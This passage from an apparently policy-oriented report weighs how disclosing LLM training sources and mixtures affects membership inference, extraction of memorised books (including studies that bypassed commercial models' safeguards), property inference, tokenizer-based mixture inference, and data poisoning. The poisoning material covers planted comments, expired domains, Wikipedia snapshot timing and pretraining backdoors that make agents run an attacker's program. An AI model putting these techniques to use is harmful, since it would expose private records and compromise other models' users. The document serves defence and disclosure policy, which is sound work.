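These early models were tiny, and many had trained on the same records dozens of times. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested LiRA under conditions closer to those of a modern language model. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on text from C4, a large collection of web pages. The largest training sets contained 50 million examples.

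The attacker in these experiments knew a great deal about the data, since the reference models trained on random selections from the same pool of text as the target. Even so, the attack had only modest success against models that had trained once on a typical amount of text for their size, with an AUC between 0.547 and 0.699. Doubling the number of reference models from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%, so adding more would not have helped much.

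Training repeatedly on the same data made the attack considerably stronger. For one small model, the AUC was 0.620 after training once on a full dataset and 0.744 after training twice on half of it. For a larger model, it reached 0.797 after ten passes through the data. Longer texts and texts used late in training were often more exposed. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could infer that a text was in the training data and how easily they could extract that text.

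These results suggest that a list of sources would add little to an attack on Heron's pretraining data, because Heron trained on each document only once. The attacker would also have to train many reference models, and a list of sources would not reduce that work. But the experiments leave the risk uncertain for the largest commercial models, which have far more than a billion parameters. When Hayes and colleagues kept the amount of text fixed, larger models were more vulnerable. They also did not repeat the attack with poorly matched data, so their results roughly show the most a well-informed attacker could achieve but don't measure how much risk a disclosure adds.

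Publishing mixture weights might expose people more than naming the sources does. Anyone who knows how much text a source contains and how much of the training it supplied can work out how many times the model trained on it. If a developer repeated a small collection of personal letters ten times, publishing the mixture weights would direct attackers to the people most at risk.

Some newer attacks have much higher reported scores. In *Pop Quiz Attack*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) turn a text into multiple-choice questions and infer membership from the model's answers. They report an average AUC of 0.873 across six language models, including GPT-4o. Their attack is not necessarily stronger than LiRA, because the two studies used different models and data. A fair comparison would require running both attacks on the same models, with the same members and non-members.

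The choice of non-members can make an attack look much better than it is. Hayes and colleagues note that several earlier studies reported an AUC of about 0.8 using members from before a model's training cutoff and non-members from after it. An attack could succeed there by recognising recent topics. Hayes and colleagues avoided this by assigning texts to the two groups at random.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reduced the problem in one test by comparing old and new versions of the same Wikipedia articles. The attack needs only a model's text output, so it works on commercial models whose probabilities are hidden. The attacker supplies the opening of a document, collects many continuations and checks how much they overlap with the document's actual text. The attack worked less well on GPT-4o than on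 OpenAI's older models.

Fine-tuning, further training on a smaller dataset, may carry more risk than pretraining because developers often repeat the data and it can include private records. Researchers have begun to design attacks for this stage, including the one in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026). Disclosure can help them measure the risk. Hallinan and colleagues built a test for the TÜLU family of models because its developers had published both the datasets they chose for fine-tuning and those they considered but left out. The test used the chosen data as members and the rest as non-members.

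### How a disclosure changes the odds

Most experiments use equal numbers of members and non-members. In practice, an attacker may be looking for a few members among a large number of candidates, and then even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, therefore recommend calculating the share of flagged records that really are members. If π is the prior, meaning the probability of membership before the attack, this share is

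π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

A weak test might flag 2% of members and 1% of non-members. The table shows the results of applying such a test to 10,000 records with a prior of 1% and with a prior of 80%.

| | Prior of 1% | Prior of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 | 8,000 |
| Members flagged | 2 | 160 |
| Non-members flagged | 99 | 20 |
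| Flagged records that are members | 2% | 89% |

A positive result from the test doubles the odds of membership in both cases. An attacker who starts at 1% still knows very little after a positive result. If a disclosure raises the prior to 80%, the attacker is fairly sure before running the test, and a positive result adds only nine percentage points.

Stronger attacks also become less reliable when members are rare. Jebreel and colleagues ran the LiRA attack on image classifiers trained to avoid overfitting, and set the threshold using only the reference models, as a real attacker must. In one experiment, they aimed for one false alarm per 100,000 non-members but got about 33 per 100,000 on average. About 91% of the flagged records were members when a tenth of the candidates were, but only 67% when a hundredth were. The flagged records also varied considerably between runs, so a single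 positive result would be poor evidence about one person.

A disclosure can raise the prior. Suppose someone has a post from the patient forum in Heron's corpus. If the company says only that it trained on web pages and online forums, that person might put the chance that the post was included at 1%. If the company then names the forum and reveals that its filters kept 80% of the archive, the estimate rises to 80%.

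Heron would reveal less by naming the forum without saying what share of the posts it kept. Filters can discard most of a source, as Olmo 3's did with its web pages. If Heron's filters kept only 4% of the posts, the prior for any one post would be 4%, and a positive result from the weak test would raise it to about 8%. But a member who wrote 37 posts would have a 78% chance of having at least one in the corpus, assuming the filters treated each post independently. A reader could be fairly sure that the company had used that person's writing, but not that it had used any particular post.

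When a website has only one author, such as a novelist's personal site, naming it as a source is enough to reveal that the person's writing was in the training data. Readers can learn this without access to the model, so no defence built into the model can prevent it.

The harm depends on what membership reveals. An attacker usually needs the text to run the test. An employer who already has a post about a diagnosis gains little by confirming that Heron trained on it. Membership is more sensitive when it reveals something the record does not. In Homer and colleagues' case, a DNA profile might not indicate any illness, but membership in a study of patients would.

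Disclosing a data source can make it sensitive to learn that a particular record was used in training. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on letters to an addiction clinic, and someone has a copy of one letter that mentions only a change of address. Learning that the company used the letter would reveal almost nothing about the writer if the source is described as "correspondence", but would suggest that the writer was a patient if the clinic is named. For such a source, the company could publish the type of organisation without its name and give the name to a regulator.

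### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy, which statistical agencies use to protect published tables, can also protect a model's training data. In ordinary training, the developer repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce its loss on a small batch of examples. The usual private method, DP-SGD, calculates a separate adjustment for each example and shrinks any that exceeds a fixed limit. It then sums the adjustments and adds random noise to the total. The limit stops any one example from changing the model much, and the noise makes it hard to tell whether that example was used.

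Applied to training, the definition limits how much more likely any resulting model can be with a given record than without it. The factor is at most *e*^ε, so after examining the model,

odds of membership afterwards ≤ *e*^ε × odds of membership before.

Everything else the attacker knows, including a complete list of the sources, affects only the odds before the attack. The factor by which the attack can multiply those odds depends on how the developer trained the model, so no disclosure can increase it. With ε = 1, an attacker who starts out 1% confident that a person's data was used can become at most 2.7% confident, and one who starts at 80% can reach at most 92%. DP-SGD normally provides a slightly looser guarantee, which allows a very small probability of exceeding this limit.

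The guarantee doesn't prevent a disclosure from raising the prior from 1% to 80%. It also covers only what the developer counts as one record. If a record is a single post, the protection for someone who wrote 37 posts could be as weak as *e*^(37ε), which at ε = 1 is effectively no protection. Protecting the whole person means treating everything they wrote as one record, which again requires knowing who wrote what.

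Private training also takes more computing power and lowers model quality. Jebreel and colleagues consider ε meaningful only up to about 1, and say that these drawbacks have restricted its use in practice. In *MEMBERSHIP-DOCTOR*, DP-SGD cut the average accuracy of small image classifiers from 69% to 50% on a task with 10 categories, and from 33% to 9% on one with 100. Even with that loss, the privacy guarantee was not useful, since He and colleagues cite an ε of more than 4 billion for one such model. But those models had only about 10,000 training images each. The same amount of noise does less damage when a developer spreads it over more examples, so these results are not a reliable estimate of how much quality a large language model would lose today.

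Ordinary methods of preventing overfitting don't guarantee privacy, but they can have much smaller downsides. For one image task, Jebreel and colleagues found that they reduced the share of members LiRA could identify from 10.3% to 2.7%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Starting from a model already trained on other images reduced it to 0.5%. These changes also raised the classifier's accuracy from 93.6% to 97.0%. For language models, the results on repetition suggest that removing duplicates from personal data and training on it only once would be a precaution with similarly small downsides.

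## Extraction, and what a model gives away about its own data

Membership inference usually requires the attacker to have a copy of the text. Extraction can produce text the attacker has never seen, so it is potentially more harmful. But models can reproduce only a small part of their training data, and that part is often publicly available elsewhere.

### Present, memorised and extractable text

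A text is present if it was in the training data. It is memorised if someone could reconstruct it from the model by any means, including examining the weights, and extractable if someone can get the model to output it. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) stresses that models do not memorise most of their training data. A list of sources therefore shows which texts are present, but not which ones an attacker could extract.

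A language model writes one token at a time. The probability that it continues a passage exactly for 50 tokens is the product of the probabilities it gives to each correct token:

*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀.

If each of these is 80%, the model will produce the passage about once in 70,000 attempts. If each is 95%, it will do so about once in 13.

This helps explain why repetition matters so much. Each time a model trains on a passage, the probability of each token in it tends to rise a little, and multiplying these probabilities together magnifies the effect. A developer may repeat a source deliberately, or the same passage may appear on many websites. Larger models have more parameters, so they can also store more detail about particular texts. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, credit Nicholas Carlini and others with showing in 2022 that extraction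 increases with repetition and model size.

An attacker who already has part of a document can extract the rest more easily. A forum post that opens with "I saw my doctor last week" could continue in many ways, but a long, distinctive passage may have only one continuation in the whole corpus. Cooper and colleagues gave models between 25 and 800 tokens of a book and measured how likely they were to produce the next 50. Longer passages revealed more memorised text, though the gains levelled off and parts of some books could not be extracted. An attacker who guesses an opening also has trouble telling real training text from text the model made up.

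### From fragments to whole books

According to Liu and colleagues, Carlini and others first showed in 2021 that language models could output training text word for word. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Milad Nasr and others did the same with ChatGPT in 2023 by getting around its safeguards. These studies established that extraction was possible, but not how much of any particular work a model had memorised.

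Cooper and colleagues measured this for 200 books and 14 models with public weights. They counted a 50-token passage as extractable if a model given the preceding 50 tokens would reproduce it exactly at least once in 1,000 attempts. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely. The table compares *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. For each book, it shows how much of the text falls in passages that a model would reproduce at least 1%, 10% or 50% of the time. All three models in the table had trained on Books3, which contains both novels.

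| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

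These differences don't show up in averages. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3. Model size doesn't reliably predict how much of a single work a model will reproduce either, since the much smaller Pythia model reproduced slightly more of *Sandman Slim* at the 50% level.

To check that they were not counting lucky guesses, Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on four books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training data ended. Only copyright notices and popular quotations met their threshold.

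Companies add safeguards to the models they sell, so results from open models may not apply to these commercial ones. Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the same *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but not those of the other two. The figures can't be used to rank the models, because the settings differed. They are also the highest results for one famous book. The researchers tried 11 books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered no more than 10%. Newer models have since replaced all four, and their safeguards may be better or worse.

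Liu and colleagues found that an attacker can sometimes extract a book without supplying any of its text. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on some authors' books, then prompted them with only plot descriptions of 81 other books. The models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book.

That figure should be read with care because it counts every matching run of five or more words. When the test books and fine-tuning books were by different authors, 77% of the matching words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of at least 50. But some runs exceeded 460 words, whereas GPT-4o had produced none longer than 26 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well, but fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect. The safeguards had apparently hidden the memorised text without removing it.

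### What a list of sources adds to extraction

The researchers did not need lists of the books used to train these commercial models, which the companies had not published. Ahmed and colleagues mostly tried books that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, was known to have memorised. Liu and colleagues found that their three models had memorised much the same books, with correlations of at least 0.90 between the amounts they reproduced. An attacker can therefore use an open model as a rough guide to what a closed one has memorised, at least for well-known works.

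Extraction can also reveal the sources of a model's training data. Liu and colleagues searched for their extracted passages in two collections of web text totalling more than 8 trillion tokens. About 90% of the passages longer than 150 words appeared in neither collection, but 80 of the 81 books were in Books3 or the pirate library Library Genesis. This suggests the developers trained on complete copies of the books, not just excerpts from websites.

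Naming a famous novel as a training source adds almost nothing to the risk, because an attacker could guess that it was there and can buy a copy anyway. Extraction may matter a great deal to the novelist as evidence of copying, which is a reason to disclose the source.

A deleted post is different because the training data may contain one of the few remaining copies. Suppose a member of the patient forum deleted a post about a diagnosis after the forum's owner sold the archive to the developer of Heron, the invented language model. Heron trained on each document only once, so it probably did not memorise the post unless other members quoted it in their replies.

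Suppose Heron could reproduce one forum post in 10,000. An attacker who wanted a particular post would have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting it, even if the developer named the forum. But 2,000 of the forum's 20 million posts would be extractable, so the name would be more useful to someone who wanted to embarrass any member. The date the archive was sold would help too, because it would show which deleted posts the archive might still contain. Publishing the corpus would be far worse, since it would expose every deleted post in it.

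Disclosure could add the most risk for a licensed medical archive. Suppose a company fine-tunes Heron on 50,000 private consultations from a hospital, going through them three times. Outsiders can't get the text elsewhere, and the repetition makes it easier to extract. If the company names the hospital, an attacker might guess the standard wording of its letters and use that in place of a known passage. The name would also make an extracted record easier to trace to a patient. A record of a 34-year-old teacher with a rare disease could describe many people, but perhaps only one patient at a small-town hospital.

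However, keeping the hospital's name secret wouldn't make the records safe. Zingg and colleagues call it naive to assume that unpublished training data will stay hidden, because researchers have extracted data from closed models. The company would also need to remove identifying details and duplicates before training, then test the model directly for extraction. A membership inference test is no substitute, because Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between vulnerability to membership inference and vulnerability to extraction.

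### Inferring facts about a whole dataset

Some attackers may want a statistic about the data, such as the share of a hospital's patients who have HIV, rather than individual records. Working this out from a model is called property inference. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, tested it on models fine-tuned on conversations between patients and doctors. They made datasets in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were female, then tried to estimate that share from each model's output.

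In the simpler attack, the attacker has the model generate many conversations and counts how many involve female patients. The second attack also requires similar conversations and knowledge of the base model, the training method and the size of the dataset. The attacker fine-tunes practice models on datasets with known shares of female patients and learns which words become more common as the share rises. The table gives the average errors in percentage points.

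| Base model | Trained on whole conversations, simpler attack | Trained only on doctors' answers, simpler attack | Trained only on doctors' answers, attack with similar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 2.6 | 17.8 | 8.5 |
| Pythia | 3.8 | 26.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama 3 | 1.1 | 14.5 | 8.8 |

Always guessing 50% would have been off by 13.3 points on average. The simpler attack was therefore very effective against models trained on whole conversations, but worse than that guess against models trained only on the answers. Patients usually mention their sex in the question, and models trained only on the answers did not learn to write questions.

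The last column is a rare measurement of how much knowledge about training data can help an attacker. That knowledge cut the error by 40% to 52%, though Huang and colleagues made the attack easier by taking the practice conversations from the same dataset. In one test, the error rose from about 7 points to about 20 when the practice models started from a different base model, so a company worried about this attack has some reason not to reveal which model it fine-tuned.

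Huang and colleagues also estimated how common certain medical topics were. For the Llama 3 model trained on whole conversations, the estimates were off by 0.6 percentage points for mental disorders (5.1% of conversations), 1.8 for digestive disorders (12.7%) and 4.6 for childbirth (10.6%). Estimates from the same model before fine-tuning would have been off by 3.5, 4.6 and 10.3 points, so the attack recovered real information about the dataset. None of these estimates reveals any particular patient's condition, but a hospital might still want to keep them private.

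Differential privacy offers limited protection here, because the share of female patients hardly depends on any single record. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, proposes further training that moves the model's output towards a chosen figure, such as the share of women in the general population. The developer has to decide in advance which properties to protect. This defence could also mislead an honest auditor, who would get the chosen figure instead of the true one.

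### How secret is an undisclosed mixture?

Outsiders can learn something about a pretraining mixture from the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Companies often publish it even when they keep the model closed, so customers can estimate their costs. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. The order of the merges therefore shows which pairs were most common in the tokenizer's training text.

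For example, suppose one pair of characters appears 30 times per 1,000 characters in English and 5 times in code, while another appears 10 times in English and 25 times in code. If the tokenizer merged the second pair first, that pair must have been at least as common in the mixture. With *a* as the share of English,

10*a* + 25(1 − *a*) ≥ 30*a* + 5(1 − *a*),

which means that *a* is at most 50%. Each merge adds more constraints of this kind, and thousands of them can narrow the answer to a small range.

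In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the method on tokenizers they had trained themselves. The typical error was about 0.02 percentage points per language for mixtures of five languages, and about 1.3 points for mixtures of web pages, books, code, Wikipedia and academic papers, which share more of their vocabulary. Random guesses were off by about 20 points. An attacker's examples may differ from the real data, which can increase the error. In a test with ten languages, using Wikipedia articles to analyse tokenizers trained on other web text raised the typical error from about 0.015 points to 1.7.

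The method estimated that the training data was 63% code for GPT-3.5's tokenizer and 39% non-English text for GPT-4o's. But a developer can train the tokenizer on different data from the model. Hayase and colleagues estimated that books made up 23.1% of the data for the first Llama tokenizer, whereas Meta had reported 4.5% for the model. Some developers also reuse another company's tokenizer, which then reveals little about their own data. Anthropic stopped publishing its tokenizer with Claude 3, which prevented this kind of analysis.

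A newer method estimates how common each token was in the training data and adds up the results by source. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, tested it on SmolLM, a model whose training data is public. Their estimates of the sources' shares had an average relative error of about 6%, compared with 9.1% for the older method. They already knew that SmolLM had three main sources and chose similar text to represent each one. A published list of sources would give an attacker the same help, even if it left out the shares.

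Researchers can also infer a model's data mixture from what it writes. *LLMSurgeon*, by Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), has a model generate text freely, sorts the text into categories with a classifier, and corrects for the classifier's known mistakes. The overlap between the estimated and real mixtures was 79–95% for models with six broad categories of data and 62–66% for those with 17, but only 30% for a model with 87 programming languages. An earlier study, *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024), also came close to the true shares of most of the seven sources in a small model's training data.

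The overlap scores can make the method look better than it is. Luo and colleagues estimated that 85.0% of OLMo 2's data was web text, when the true figure was 95.5%. Their overall score was 89.2%, but anyone who had simply guessed "all web text" would have scored 95.5%. Their results for Olmo 3 show where the method fails:

| Source | Actual share | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 76.9% | 75.4% |
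| Books | 12.6% | 3.4% |
| Code | 7.1% | 12.4% |
| Question-and-answer site | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Scientific papers | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Wikipedia | 0.04% | 8.3% |

The estimate for the web is good, but those for the smaller sources are nearly useless. The method can't detect a category that the researcher didn't include, and it has trouble separating similar categories. Luo and colleagues also warn that post-training may change what a model writes enough to hide the original mixture. This would affect most commercial models, which are available to outsiders only after post-training.

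With these methods, an outsider could probably work out that Heron's training data was mainly web pages, with a fair amount of code. They would be unlikely to find the patient forum, because its 0.2% share of the training text is far smaller than the methods' usual error. Withholding the broad shares therefore keeps little from a determined attacker, and knowing that 70% of the data came from the web would hardly help anyone extract a record.

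Exact mixture weights are harder to infer and may be valuable to competitors. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, suggests developers could use mixtures inferred from successful models as a starting point for their own. For privacy, the details most worth withholding from the public are the names of small private sources and how often the developer repeated them. Outsiders can't easily infer either from the model, and both would help an attacker choose what to extract.

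## Data poisoning: which facts help an outsider plant documents

Unlike membership inference and extraction, which require a finished model, poisoning has to be done before training. The poisoner doesn't know whether or when a developer will collect the planted text, or whether it will get past the filters. A disclosure helps a poisoner mainly by reducing this uncertainty.

### How often a planted document gets in

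Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment left on a web page would end up in a training dataset. To avoid harming real sites, they worked with 181,857 pages that Common Crawl had already saved. They replaced existing comments with their own text and put the pages through the published filters for Olmo 3. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

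P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

= 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%.

At that rate, an outsider would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the dataset, which can be enough to plant a simple backdoor. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting.

The figure is only a rough guide to a real attacker's chances. Anyone can see whether a page has comments, so a poisoner could skip the pages that don't, which would cut the number to about 6,300. But the sample contained only pages that Common Crawl had collected, so the estimate leaves out the chance that a crawler never visits. Many sites may also block automated comments. Graf and colleagues found that advertisements, which outsiders can also place on other people's pages, would not work because the crawler doesn't save their text.

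Each fact about the training data reduces a different part of the poisoner's uncertainty.

| Disclosed fact | What a poisoner could learn |
|---|---|
| Domain names | Which sites a crawler is likely to visit |
| List of web addresses | Exactly which files users of the dataset will download |
| Crawl dates | When the planted material has to be in place |
| Total size | What share of the data a given number of documents would make up |
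| Mixture weights | Which sources the developer repeats or mostly leaves out |
| Filter rules | What kinds of text the developer keeps |

Naming a large website helps a poisoner little, because they could guess that crawlers visit it. EU law requires a list of the domains that supplied the most text, so many of its entries would be easy to guess. Names matter more when there are few sites to choose from. Graf and colleagues point out that in a language with little text online, an attacker could more easily supply a large share of that text.

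Zingg and colleagues note that knowing the filter rules can help a poisoner get past them. But according to Graf and colleagues, nobody has yet measured how much it helps attackers when open developers publish their data sources and filters.

### Published lists of web addresses

An outsider who has a dataset's list of web addresses can be nearly certain where people will download its contents from. Each user of an image dataset such as LAION-5B downloads the images separately from the listed addresses, sometimes years after the publisher compiled the list. By then, some of the domains have expired. Anyone can buy an expired domain and put a different image at the old address, so users then download an image the publisher never checked.

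*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of ten such datasets an attacker could control in this way. The table gives the results for five.

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Images an attacker could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
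| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Older lists tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have expired, but new lists can be vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of it for under $1,000.

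Poisoning a small share of a dataset is enough to do damage. Carlini and colleagues trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) for each attack. The attacks made the model put a chosen picture in the wrong category in 60% of cases, and made a safety filter that relied on the model flag a harmless picture as explicit in 90%.

They also checked whether people still downloaded these datasets by buying six expired domains listed in each one and recording the requests they received, without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. When they searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already carried out the attack, they found none. The closest match was a domain whose new owner answered every image request with an advertisement.

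Content hashes, the kind of code that LAION compared with lists of known abuse images, prevent this attack, because almost any change to a file changes its code. The publisher lists the hash of each image next to its address, and the user's software discards any image that doesn't match. (A commitment to a whole dataset uses similar codes for another purpose, which is to make a developer's disclosures checkable.)

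But hash checks also reject images with harmless changes, such as those a website has resized. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched the originals. Strict checking would have discarded 62% of the images that users could still download. A hash that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker could design an image to fool it.

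Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six now publish hashes. The researchers also added hash checking as an option in the most widely used download tool. But three similar datasets released after the first version of their study had no hashes. Hashes protect only the people who check them, and nearly all the download scripts for two older face datasets ignored the hashes provided. LAION made checking optional because many users would rather have more images.

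Publishing the images themselves would prevent the attack too, because every user would receive the same files. Publishers often avoid this because of storage costs, copyright and privacy. A list of addresses reveals less than the full dataset and may be easier to defend in court, but it is more useful to a poisoner.

### Predictable snapshots

Timing matters most when planted material won't stay up for long. Wikipedia's volunteer editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but developers use snapshots, complete copies of the site that the Wikimedia Foundation makes twice a month. If a harmful edit is live when the snapshot reaches that article, it stays in the copy even after editors remove it from the site.

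Carlini and colleagues found that outsiders could predict when the snapshot would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour, because each snapshot went through the articles in the same order and its progress was public. They compared their predictions with how long editors had taken to reverse past changes, and made no edits themselves.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much each level of precision helps an attacker. They put the average time to detect vandalism at 2.5 hours and found that 32% of reversals took more than an hour.

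| What the poisoner knows | Chance that an edit is live when the snapshot copies the article |
|---|---|
| Only that there are two snapshots a month | 0.7% |
| The day of the snapshot | 10% |
| The time, to within an hour | 32% |

Under stricter assumptions, Carlini and colleagues estimated that a poisoner could get edits into at least 6.5% of English articles. The median for other languages was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%. They stressed that limits on editing and bans on repeat offenders would probably prevent poisoning on that scale. But these measures might not stop someone who needed to poison only a few hundred articles.

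One defence is to make the timing of snapshots unpredictable. If the snapshot visited articles in random order over 24 hours, a poisoner would know only the day, and about 90% of short-lived edits would miss the snapshot. The organisation could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Giving editors a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits they catch from 50% to 90%. These measures would slow snapshots, make the text slightly older and add some work. Neither would stop an attacker who kept restoring the edit or chose articles that few people watch. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the vulnerability.

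The same reasoning applies to a developer's crawl dates. Someone trying to time an edit that lasts a few hours would gain little from knowing that a crawl ran from January to June, but a lot from a schedule listing the hour of each visit. If a poisoner's comment stays up for a year, the poisoner doesn't need to know the dates.

### Total size and mixture weights

Researchers used to assume that a poisoner needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. At that share, an attacker would have to plant a billion tokens to poison Heron, the invented model with a trillion training tokens, and 9 billion to poison a model trained on 9 trillion. On that assumption, an attacker who knew the total size could work out how much to write and whether the attack was worth attempting.

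Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depended much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models more data, as developers normally do. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each dataset to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

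Publishing the total size of the training data therefore helps this kind of attacker very little, because the plan would be the same for a trillion tokens as for 9 trillion. Giving a broad range instead of an exact figure may protect a trade secret, but it adds almost no protection against a backdoor.

A larger dataset could even make the attack easier, because it draws on more places where an outsider can post, while the number of documents needed stays about the same. But the figure of 250 documents may not hold in other settings. Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours in models much smaller than today's largest, and put the documents directly into the training data. They did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training, or whether more complicated behaviour would need more documents. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened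 a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German when triggered.

Later work addresses some of these gaps. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text that included poisoned documents. They then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run an attacker's program when a request mentioned a file path containing a particular company's name.

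When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, the backdoor survived all the later training. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests containing the trigger. The smallest, with 0.6 billion, did so for 13.1%. The models almost never produced it without the trigger, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

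That experiment used far more than 250 poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues also tried fewer documents with a different trigger, a rare string of characters. With 2,500 documents, the backdoor worked on only 1.4% of test prompts, though they trained only one model with that amount. The number of documents needed probably depends on how complicated the behaviour is and how reliably the attacker wants it to work.

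Their attacker knew nothing about the mixture of sources, the model's design or its post-training. Once the documents are in the pretraining data, an attacker may not need any of those facts, so keeping them secret would be a weak defence.

Graf and colleagues got less alarming results for poisoning without a trigger. They tried to make models prefer one company to its rival, such as Boeing to Airbus. Before post-training, the poison increased the largest model's preference for the chosen company by 19 percentage points. Afterwards only 2.6 points remained, and larger models generally kept less of the effect than smaller ones. These results may differ from those for backdoors because clean post-training can correct a general preference but may never include a backdoor's trigger.

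The share of poisoned data can still matter for other goals. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies attacks that make a model worse at predicting ordinary text, and analyses how the damage depends on the poisoned share. A poisoner planning such an attack would want to know the total size of the training data.

Total size can also matter in fine-tuning, where the datasets are small. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. But in *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that a subtler attack on a model's opinions depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. Poisoning 2,000 examples out of 5,000 had about the same effect as poisoning 4,000 out of 10,000. Knowing the size of a fine-tuning dataset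 could therefore help a contractor who writes some of the examples, but it would be of little use to someone posting on public websites, who has almost no chance of supplying 40% of it.

There is less evidence about mixture weights, which can show what sources a developer repeats. Olmo 3 trained on its computer code about three times on average, so it would have trained on a planted code file about three times too. These experiments did not establish whether training on one document three times has the same effect as training on three documents once. If it does, a poisoner could plant a third as many documents. Hu and colleagues also say that nobody knows how well poisoning works in mid-training, when developers give extra weight to high-quality sources.

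Outsiders can already estimate the broad shares, so the fact most worth keeping from a poisoner would be that a developer repeatedly trains on a small source where anyone can post.

### Searching open data for poison

Publishing the whole dataset lets defenders search it for poisoned documents. Carlini and colleagues could look for the expired-domain attack only because the lists of web addresses were public. If someone discovers a backdoor's trigger, researchers can search an open corpus for it, find the pages it came from and warn other developers who use the same source. Only the developer can run that search on a closed corpus.

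Finding planted documents without knowing the trigger is much harder. In the more effective version of the attack by Hu and colleagues, the documents looked like ordinary technical writing and stated that a certain file path called for a certain command. A few thousand such documents would be easy to overlook among billions. Zingg and colleagues conclude that open data does not meaningfully help people detect poisoned models.

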